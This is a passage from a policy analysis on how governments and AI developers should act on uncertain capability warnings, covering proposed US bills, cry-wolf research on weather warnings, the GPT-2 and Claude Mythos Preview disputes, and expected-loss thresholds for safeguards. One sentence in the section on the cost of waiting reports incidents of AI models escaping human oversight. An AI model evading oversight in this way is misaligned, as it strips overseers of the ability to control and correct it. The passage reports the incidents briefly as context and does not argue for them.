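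A mild legal status could therefore last the longest. Suppose an unneeded EU designation costs a company €300,000 a month in extra testing and reporting (an invented figure). That would add up to €18 million over five years, but the company might never have seen enough at stake in any one month to pay lawyers and experts to contest the decision. By then the model would probably be obsolete, but the company might still be doing the same testing and reporting for its successors.

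The evidence for this pattern comes from one order and a few safeguards. The shutdown might have lasted much longer if the government had had less reason to restore access, or if the company had been smaller and had no federal customers.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. If one became law, an inflated capability score could lead directly to a legal ban on release, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act provides for.

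Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. An approval requirement matters most when test results are ambiguous, because officials who can't decide what a score means can keep a model off the market just by withholding approval. With only a power to block, they would have to make a decision and defend it.

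The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and says the emergency power is limited to serious and immediate danger. Due process would help the developer of a wrongly blocked model much more if it were fast, because a six-month appeal does little for a model that the developer expects to replace in four months.

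The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Inflated scores distort measured growth only when the inflation differs between models. If two successive models' scores are both 4 points too high, the measured growth is still correct. But if leaked questions pile up, so that the older model's score is 2 points too high and the newer one's is 6, a true gain of 4 points looks like 8. Evaluators could avoid much of this error by giving both models the same new, unpublished questions.

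None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, though earlier drafts would have. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act's three-year ban on state laws aimed at AI model development, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar override in a September Senate draft. Without an override, states can set stricter rules, but if California also gained a shutdown power, a developer could clear its model with federal evaluators and still have to convince the state. One contaminated test might lead to separate federal and state orders, each with its own process for getting it lifted.

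When a law requires more evidence before officials can act, they will block fewer safe models by mistake, but they will also be slower to stop a dangerous one. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

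### The cost of waiting

Governments can respond to uncertain capability claims by holding off on strict rules until the evidence improves. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) argued for this in May, after the White House had reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more companies access to an earlier Mythos model. Uren doubted that the restriction would achieve much, because another model with similar hacking abilities was already widely available. It could also do harm, because companies with access were using the model defensively; Mozilla, for example, had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. Uren wanted the government to first find out how many serious flaws each new model uncovers, whether software makers fix them, and how well older models do at the same work.

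These are sensible questions, and answers would make an overreaction less likely. But getting answers takes time, and a model could actually cross the capability threshold in the meantime. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups urged senators to adopt binding standards and mandatory independent audits, citing whistleblower accounts and a summer of incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight. Newsom's office likewise argued that the risk of catastrophe will grow if oversight doesn't keep up with the technology. The incidents make a good case for audits and incident reports. They are weaker support for blocking a model because of a test score, since they don't show how accurately anyone had measured the models' abilities.

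The June order is a reason not to wait too long to legislate. Congress had not given officials a specific process for blocking an AI release, and they used export controls instead. These controls distinguish between people by nationality, which had little to do with how dangerous any particular user was. A law that let officials restrict only the functions that worried them, and required them to explain why, might have harmed users much less.

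Passing a law would not fix this immediately. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency halting powers almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's newest model. The delay would also make false alarms harder to avoid, since for much of that time officials could halt a model without the full system of standards and evaluations meant to help them decide whether they should.

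## Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

A government that halts a safe model, or a developer that warns of a danger nobody then sees, may find it harder to persuade people the next time. The tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false is called the cry-wolf effect. Laboratory experiments usually show some effect, but field studies in places that get many tornado warnings disagree with one another. No study has measured the effect for warnings about AI capabilities, so judgments about AI must rely on evidence from other fields and a few public disputes.

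### Electric shocks and icy roads

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) described a long series of experiments in which volunteers expected an electric shock. In the basic version, three warnings in a row led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to take protective action. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz reported that false alarms affected both fear and protective behaviour. The two seemed to go together, so in a later experiment he tried to separate them by changing how long volunteers had to decide.

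A volunteer in such an experiment learns within minutes whether the warning was true, and nobody disputes the answer. People who receive warnings about AI models rarely get an answer that is both quick and undisputed.

LeClerc and Joslyn tested a more ordinary decision in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), and varied how often the alarms were false. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. He analysed the choices of 354 students who played the manager of a road company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting paid off whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20 percent.

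A computer aid advised the students when to salt. For some it recommended salting at a 10 percent chance of a freeze, and for others only at 20, 30 or 40 percent. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The results for students who got the advice without any probabilities were:

| Aid recommends salting at | Nights it did so | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
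| 10% chance | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 1.05 |
| 20% chance | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 1.11 |
| 30% chance | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 1.10 |
| 40% chance | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 0.99 |

A compliance score of 1 means students made the same choices as others who got no advice. Even the best score here is only slightly above 1, so the students mostly ignored the aid. On average, they would have lost less by salting every night.

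Trust generally rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance was highest when the false-alarm rate was intermediate. An aid that missed 11 of 18 freezes gave people little reason to follow it, even though it had raised only eight false alarms. The differences were also small, and moving the aid's threshold from 20 to 30 percent had no statistically significant effect on trust or compliance.

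Part of the reason may be that every version of the aid was wrong more often than right when it recommended salting. The share of false alarms ranged only from 53 to 68 percent, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed an aid that was wrong one time in ten.

### Tornado warnings

Roughly three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Forecasters call this share the false alarm ratio:

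false alarm ratio = false alarms / (correct alarms + false alarms)

The false alarm ratio, the share of alarms that are false, differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe cases that set off an alarm. In the earlier invented example of a capability test with an upward bias, about 22 percent of alarms were right, so the false alarm ratio was about 78 percent. A badly inflated test could therefore be about as unreliable as a tornado warning.

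Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the country with higher and lower false-alarm ratios from 1986 to 2004, using a statistical model to allow for other differences between tornadoes. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (a typical difference between areas) went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. They estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had cut deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

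These effects are large, but the evidence is indirect because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored warnings. Areas with many false alarms could also differ in ways the model did not account for, such as how easily people can reach a solid shelter.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done, usually within a month of the event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves, and in particular to take shelter. They estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 percent. If 70 percent of people act in one county, about 66 percent would act in a county with a ratio ten points higher.

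People seemed to notice few of the false alarms. Asked how frequent they were on a scale of one to ten, about 65 percent answered one or two, though the false alarm ratio was above 50 percent in most areas. Once Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, a county's actual ratio did not predict people's answers. Nor did those answers predict behaviour. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who don't believe there have been many. People may learn from experience without being able to report it, or the counties may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" and call for more research.

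The largest of these surveys found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

One possible reason for the difference is that false alarms were very common everywhere. The false alarm ratio in these people's counties averaged about 87 percent, and about 30 percent of them lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. Some of those counties may have had only a few warnings, which would make the ratio noisy and could hide a modest effect. But if the cry-wolf effect were very strong, almost nobody in the region would have responded to warnings.

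Lim and colleagues found similar disagreement in their review of earlier work, with some researchers linking false alarms to less sheltering and others finding no clear link. LeClerc cites hurricane research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again. False alarms seem most likely to have a modest effect that depends heavily on circumstances, although the casualty figures suggest that even a modest change in behaviour can lead to deaths.

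### What makes the effect larger or smaller

People judge a false alarm partly by whether anyone was to blame. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, over 80 percent understood it as a predicted event that did not happen. Most of these people also volunteered an opinion about responsibility. Some described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and others a warning that nobody should have issued. A few said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

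A near miss can look like a false alarm. If a tornado turns away a mile outside town, the warning was about a real tornado, but most residents saw nothing. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, says the public can sometimes find it hard to tell the two apart. It advises authorities to explain why each occurs and to tell people what is still unknown about a threat. A warning that works can also look like a false alarm, because if people respond by removing the danger, outsiders see only that the disaster never came.

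Explanations given in advance seem to help little. In earlier experiments with the road-salting task, LeClerc told some students how the aid worked and that following it would give better results in the long run, but this made no difference. On average, students followed the advice for three nights before abandoning it. An explanation after a false alarm might help more. LeClerc cites research in which drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause, and Breznitz wrote a chapter on restoring credibility this way.

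The remedy with the best evidence is stating the probability. When LeClerc's aid recommended salting at a 20 percent chance, also showing students the actual probability raised their compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and lowered the expected cost of their choices from about $1,050 a night to $991. Trust rose too, though in this comparison the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Stating the probability helped much more than reducing the number of false alarms did.

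Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found the same in a simpler game. In each of 100 rounds, students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. When the cost was 75 tokens, paying made sense only if the loss was quite likely, so a forecast that called for paying worked as an alarm. Students given only a recommendation to pay followed it 62 percent of the time. Students shown only the probability of a loss made the right choice 88 percent of the time in the same situation.

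Each earlier wrong forecast made students less likely to respond to the next alarm. Bolton and Katok estimate that it lowered the odds of responding by roughly 5 percent when students saw probabilities and 9 percent when they saw only recommendations, leaving aside what they learned with practice. They think bare recommendations had the larger effect because they convey false certainty. Someone who hears "pay now" and then loses nothing feels misled, while someone who hears "80 percent" knows that the other 20 percent will sometimes happen. Explaining how the recommendations were calculated did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

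Stating a low probability can discourage people from taking precautions, which is a problem when warning about rare disasters. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was the better choice when the chance of a freeze was about 17 to 23 percent, but students who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature forecast. They may have taken the low probability to mean they didn't need to act. LeClerc proposed telling people how much more likely than usual an event is, but acknowledged that this can make them too cautious.

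Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), as reported by Lim and colleagues, found that missed tornadoes as well as false alarms lowered people's trust in the US National Weather Service and their intention to respond next time. A forecaster therefore can't protect credibility just by warning less often.

After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent". The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the national false alarm ratio then fell from 73 percent in 2011 to 70 percent in 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75 to 58 percent. Some of the missed storms were probably harmless, but forecasters missed many more tornadoes for a small reduction in false alarms. Simmons and Sutter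 had estimated that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the agency could not save lives by trading one kind of error for the other.

False alarms can also delay people's response to later warnings. In Carnation, Washington, where a warning siren had sounded falsely eight times, one resident said in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. She thought waiting was probably the wrong decision, but she no longer trusted the siren.

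### GPT-2

The AI warning that people most often cite as a false alarm is OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it released only a much smaller version because it was concerned that people might use the full one to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and wrote that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

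Many people now remember GPT-2 as the model that OpenAI called too dangerous to release, and they cite it as evidence that AI companies exaggerate. The original announcement was hedged, but people remember the warning without its uncertainty, so it now resembles the bare recommendations in Bolton and Katok's game. OpenAI had no capability thresholds at the time, so the case was not strictly a false alarm. It was a precaution against misuse, and no such misuse was visible during the nine months of staged release.

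### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, in April 2026, Anthropic gave a much more specific warning. It announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and said the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme with up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws before attackers could use them.

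Officials in several countries soon met with banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules for how companies release new models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the warning as "fear-based marketing". The charge has some merit, because saying that a model is too powerful to sell freely also advertises it, and Anthropic gained attention and stature from the announcement. But Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting access, at least for a while. Altman had an interest in dismissing the warning, since OpenAI sells a competing model, GPT-5.5, and would not want customers to think Anthropic was far ahead. OpenAI had faced much the same accusation over GPT-2.

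Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (May 20, 2026) reported a gap in views between policymakers and people who do security work. Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about the model's practical effects. A researcher with early access told Reuters that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle. The hard part was checking the flaws, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the security firm Halcyon, pointed out that attackers had become very good without AI.

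These people know the field well, but several of them work for companies that sell security products, and a model that finds flaws by itself could compete with some of those products or give customers a reason to buy others. Their comments were also mostly about consequences. Attackers who already have more unpatched flaws than they can use may gain little from even a much better tool for finding them. The same researcher accepted that Mythos Preview could find more flaws with less detailed instructions, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. Nine days before the article appeared, Google announced the first known case of a major criminal group using AI to discover an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale.

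In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had less at stake than the companies did. The paper treated separately two abilities that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and building an exploit (a working method of attacking through a known flaw).

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Those intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend. Other evidence also suggested that Mythos Preview was ahead. It completed the whole attack on one of the UK AI Security Institute's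 simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

Epoch AI also explained why some people saw no difference between the two models. Some early comparisons used an unfinished, weaker version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Such saturated tests can make it hard to rule out dangerous capabilities in a weak model, as Anthropic found in biology, but here they made a real advance look like hype.

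The evidence was much less clear for finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

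The hardest test may have been curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools did. A test on one program can't show whether that is true in general, and curl may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably that it raised fewer false positives and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

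Anthropic had claimed a leap in two abilities, but the evidence clearly supported only one, so the warning was partly overstated, or at least partly unproven. It was still a reasonable warning, not marketing in Altman's sense, because the model was months ahead of the trend at building exploits. The claim about severe consequences is harder to judge. Sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 had come out without causing a catastrophe, but it was probably the weaker model. Mythos Preview had gone mainly to defenders, so the absence of attacks with it is weak evidence of what attackers could have done.

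Later events also supported Anthropic's warning more than the accusation that restricting its model was just a sales technique. After OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for hacking, it planned to limit access to the model's most powerful hacking tools, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was right about its model in April, since Astra was a later system. But the accusation is difficult to maintain when both companies have chosen to restrict a model because of its hacking ability.

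The dispute did not obviously make officials less responsive either. Three weeks after the Reuters article, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to the next Mythos models, and by the end of the year Congress and California were considering powers to block or shut down models. GPT-2's reputation had not stopped governments from reacting to Mythos Preview. A strong cry-wolf effect would have made officials act less, but stronger models and new incidents could easily have hidden a weaker effect. The effect might also be larger among people who never see the evidence behind a warning.

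### Asking others to act

Anthropic has described how a developer can lose credibility even when nobody accuses it of exaggerating. When test results are ambiguous, a company can still put safeguards on its own model, but it has a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

The Claude Opus 4 activation shows why it is hard to persuade others to act on precautionary evidence. The model's uplift in the planning exercise was below Anthropic's limit, but too close to it for the company's comfort. If Anthropic had asked a competitor to delay a similar model on this evidence, the competitor could have replied that the result was within the acceptable range. A government official would have had the same trouble defending a legal order. A company can sensibly activate its own precautions when it can't rule out danger, but other people usually require much stronger evidence before they accept large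 costs.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, adds that if one company slowed its work alone on such evidence, others might see it as crying wolf. Suppose a developer stops for six months while its competitors carry on and release similar models. If no disaster follows, outsiders may conclude that the pause was unnecessary, and the developer will have lost money and credibility. Its next warning would then get less attention, even if it rested on much better evidence.

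False alarms could plausibly weaken later warnings, but this argument is convenient for a company that would rather not slow down. On its own, it would also count against almost any precaution taken before the evidence is overwhelming. The weather research gives it only limited support. False alarms sometimes reduce the response to later warnings, but failing to warn of a disaster also reduces trust. A company that kept quiet about its doubts before a disaster would probably lose far more credibility than one that paused unnecessarily.

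Whether a false alarm weakens later warnings also depends heavily on how the company presents the pause. If it says "this model is dangerous" and nothing bad happens, people may conclude that it was wrong. One quiet year doesn't refute a claim that there is perhaps a 10 percent chance the model could cause serious harm. Anthropic was similarly careful when it said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, though it gave no number. Careful wording protects a company's credibility but weakens its request for others to act, so wording alone can't fully solve the problem.

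### What a quiet outcome proves

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, and the blogger Scott Alexander have both argued that warnings that don't come true do not refute the case for caution. Alexander argues that someone who wants to warn of a danger in time, but doesn't know exactly where it lies, will usually warn too early, perhaps several times. Suppose engineers don't know how much weight an old bridge can carry, and one of them objects when a 10-tonne lorry crosses, then a 15-tonne lorry, then a 20-tonne lorry. Each safe crossing shows that the bridge can hold that weight, but not that it can hold 40 tonnes, and the engineer's worry becomes more justified as the lorries get heavier.

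Each new AI model is usually more capable than the last. GPT-2 did little visible harm, which is good evidence about the risk from GPT-2 and similar models, but very weak evidence about the risk from a model that can attack a computer network without help.

How much a run of quiet outcomes should count depends on how confident the warnings were. Suppose a company issues ten warnings, each giving a 5 percent chance of serious harm, and the chances are independent. If the company is right about the risk, the chance that all ten pass without harm is

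0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A sceptic who thinks the true risk is 0.5 percent each time would put the chance of the same quiet record at about 95 percent. Someone who first thought the company and the sceptic equally likely to be right should now think there is about a 39 percent chance that the company is right. The company has lost some credibility, but fairly little for ten warnings. If it had given a 50 percent chance each time, the chance of a quiet record would have been only about 0.1 percent, and people would be right to stop listening.

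Grace's and Alexander's argument is about what people ought to conclude, so it doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect in how they behave. The students in Bolton and Katok's game had good forecasts and still responded less after some of those forecasts proved wrong. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with AI warnings, but it could be fairly simple. Researchers could show officials or security staff a series of realistic warnings, vary how many prove false and whether each comes with a probability, and measure how they respond to the next one.

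Until someone does, developers could at least make their warnings possible to score by naming the ability, giving a rough probability that the model has it, and setting a date for reporting back. OpenAI came close with Astra, reporting a finding 25 days after its first announcement. A low probability might still lead people to do too little, as it did with the icy roads, so developers would also need to explain why a 10 percent chance is worth acting on.

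## How far should unequal costs lower the bar for acting?

A 10 percent chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold can be worth acting on if missing a crossing would be far worse than applying unneeded safeguards. This is asymmetric loss, where one kind of error is much worse than the other. The larger the difference, the less certain a developer needs to be before acting. The action probability is the probability of a crossing above which applying safeguards leads to smaller losses on average than not applying them.

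### Deriving the action probability

Let C be the added cost of the stricter safeguards, beyond those the model would need anyway, and let L be the loss that a dangerous model could cause without them. Let e be the safeguards' effectiveness, the share of that loss they would prevent, from 0 to 1. Let q be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold and that the crossing would lead to the loss.

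If the developer doesn't act, its expected cost is qL. If it acts, it pays C for certain and still faces the part of the loss that the safeguards fail to prevent, which is (1 − e)qL on average. Acting is cheaper when

C + (1 − e)qL < qL

which simplifies to

q > C / (eL)

If safeguards cost 1 (C = 1), the loss is 100 (L = 100) and safeguards prevent all of it (e = 1), the bar is 1 percent. Of 100 models exactly at the bar, one on average would cause the loss without safeguards. Safeguards on all 100 would cost 100, the same as the loss they prevent, so the developer breaks even with 99 false alarms for each true one. If safeguards prevent only half the loss, the bar rises to 2 percent and the developer breaks even at 49 false alarms for each true one.

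These ratios apply to models exactly at the bar. Most alarms would concern models above it, so a smaller share of all alarms would be false. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) gives a formula for weather warnings. If forecast probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and warnings were issued at 1 percent or higher, only about half of the warnings would be false.

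*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which is about allocating donated kidneys, uses a slightly different formula that counts only the costs of mistakes. If a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs β, the bar is 1/(1 + β). With β = 100 that is 0.99 percent, practically the same as before. The two formulas differ more when the costs are close together, because C/(eL) also includes the cost of safeguards on models that turn out to need them. Unequal costs can also raise the bar. In the kidney paper's main results, a false negative costs half as much as a false positive, which puts the bar at two-thirds.

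### From a crossing to a loss

Capability tests give evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but q also includes the chance that a crossing leads to harm. Let p be the probability of a crossing and h the probability that a crossing would lead to the loss. Then q = p × h, and the bar for p alone is

p > C / (ehL)

If only one crossing in ten would lead to the loss, the 1 percent bar for the loss becomes a 10 percent bar for a crossing. At that bar, there are nine false alarms for each correct one. A developer that left out h, the chance that a crossing leads to the loss, would set the bar for a crossing ten times too low.

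The probability h should count only harm that the model adds, since safeguards on the model can't stop attacks that would have happened without it. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The difference gives a rough estimate of h in biology, about 0.95 percent a year.

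The same experts thought a set of countermeasures would lower the risk to 0.4 percent. That would remove 0.85 of the added 0.95 points, so e would be about 0.9. But the countermeasures included keeping the weights of all leading models private and legally requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A single developer can't do either, so e for its own safeguards is probably much lower.

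Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates h and L together for attacks by individuals or very small groups. He considers a scenario in which AI lets an extra 10 percent of people with science or engineering degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers write workable plans. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. That increase would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion.

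Over three months, the expected loss would be about $25 billion. If a developer's safeguards prevented half of it, the broad safeguards in the earlier invented example, which cost $113 million, would be worthwhile when the chance of a crossing was above 0.9 percent. The narrow ones, which cost $18 million, would be worthwhile above about 0.14 percent. The Active Site trial found no gain near the size Righetti assumes, so the models of mid-2025 may well not have crossed this threshold. But it would be hard to show from one trial with 153 people that the chance of a crossing was under 1 percent.

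### Adding lost trust

A false alarm may also weaken the response to later warnings, though studies disagree about how much. Suppose each false alarm makes people 2 percentage points less likely to respond to one later warning. That warning has a 20 percent chance of being true, and the loss at stake is again 100. The false alarm then adds

T = 0.02 × 0.20 × 100 = 0.4

to the expected loss. (People who ignore the warning also save the cost of responding, but that is only 0.02.) The developer incurs T only if the alarm is false. If e = 1 and every crossing leads to the loss, the bar becomes

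(C + T) / (L + T) = 1.4 / 100.4 ≈ 1.4 percent

So lost trust raises the bar from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent. If the damage carried over to ten such warnings, T would be 4 and the bar would be about 4.8 percent.

Missing a disaster also reduces trust, which has the opposite effect and lowers the bar slightly. Even if a miss reduced the response to the later warning by 10 points, the loss would rise only from 100 to 102, and the bar would fall from 1.39 to 1.37 percent.

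### Roulston and Smith's model

These calculations assume that the response to a warning falls by a fixed amount. Roulston and Smith instead let the response depend on how readily forecasters issue warnings, and they get a much higher bar.

The paper starts with Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 to protect three sheep worth $200 each, so the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is $60/$600, or 0.1. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance of a wolf, even though up to 90 percent of his alarms might then be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped coming when about 67 percent of his alarms had been false.

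The best threshold doesn't change just because some people don't respond to warnings. If 60 percent of people respond no matter how many false alarms there have been, the cost of responding and the benefit shrink in the same proportion, so the best threshold is still C/L. It changes only when more false alarms lead fewer people to respond.

In Roulston and Smith's simplest case, forecast probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold. When responding costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58 percent. If forecasters warn at 1 percent, they cover nearly every disaster, but only 1 percent of people respond, which avoids about 1 percent of losses. If they warn at 58 percent, they cover two-thirds of disasters and 58 percent of people respond, which avoids about 38 percent of losses.

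That is an extreme assumption about how people behave. Under a milder one, about 79 percent of people respond if forecasters use a 30 percent threshold for warnings, and about 40 percent respond if they use a 1 percent threshold. With C/L at 0.01, the best threshold is then about 30 percent, which cuts expected costs by more than half compared with a 1 percent threshold.

Roulston and Smith's argument supports a higher bar for acting when the benefit depends on other people, as when a company asks competitors to slow down or a government to intervene. It doesn't extend to a developer's own safeguards. A filter on weapons questions, for example, works whether or not the public trusts the developer's warnings. These results therefore don't mean that a developer should wait for a 30 or 58 percent chance before applying such safeguards.

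Even for warnings to others, the case for a much higher threshold is uncertain. Roulston and Smith assumed how people's response to warnings depends on the threshold, and they acknowledge that researchers understand this relationship poorly. The gain from adjusting the threshold also falls below 5 percent when confident forecasts are rare and people tolerate false alarms badly, and both conditions could easily hold for warnings about AI. Roulston and Smith also favour stating the probability, because a bare warning hides the forecaster's assumptions about other people's costs and their patience with false alarms.

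*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) simulates 1,000 years of flood warnings in which trust rises and falls. Even when responding to a warning cost nothing, forecasters did best by avoiding very low thresholds, because false alarms reduced the response to later floods. The choice of threshold mattered more in well-protected places, where floods were rare and forecasters had few chances to regain trust. This somewhat conflicts with Roulston and Smith's result that adjusting for rare events gains little. AI systems may also cross dangerous capability thresholds only rarely, but neither model has been fitted to warnings about AI.

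### The case for a very low bar

A large enough potential loss can justify expensive precautions even when it is unlikely. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. He finds that spending at least 1 percent of national output every year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if he gives no weight to future generations. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

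The argument for a lower bar is stronger because a developer can remove an unneeded filter next month, but nobody can undo an epidemic or recall a stolen model. Acting first also gives the developer time to gather evidence. But a false alarm is limited to a few weeks of unneeded safeguards only if the developer then removes them, which developers have rarely done.

*When should the fire alarm go off* tests a threshold model with odds that are wrong by a factor of 20, and finds that underestimating the danger can do far more harm than overestimating it. Suppose C = 1 and L = 100, and the true probability is 5 percent but the developer believes it is 0.25 percent. The developer does nothing and faces an expected loss of 5, when acting would have limited the loss to 1. If the true probability is 0.25 percent and the developer believes it is 5 percent, it acts and loses 1 to avoid an expected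 loss of 0.25. The loss from underestimating can be many times C, which is the most that overestimating can waste on one model.

Taken to its limit, though, this reasoning makes testing pointless. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. To prevent that loss, spending $113 million on fully effective safeguards would be worthwhile even at a probability of one in 30 million. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance of a crossing at 10 percent. To lower that estimate to 1 percent, it needs a test result that is 11 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, and to lower it to one in 30 million, the result must be more than three million times as likely. No capability test gives evidence nearly that strong, so the developer would apply the safeguards whatever the tests found.

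Lost trust keeps the bar from falling that far if the later warning concerns an equally large loss. In the earlier example, T is 0.4 percent of L and grows with it, so the bar can't drop below about 0.4 percent, however large the loss. This limit matters most for public warnings, since safeguards that a developer applies quietly do little to reduce trust.

### Guesses about costs

Nobody knows L, and the estimates vary so much that someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing a convenient value. Righetti's 90 percent range for expected deaths after a crossing runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a factor of about 250. Eleven reviewers gave a median of 8,000, compared with his 14,000. The cost of safeguards is uncertain too, though the narrow and broad examples differ only about sixfold.

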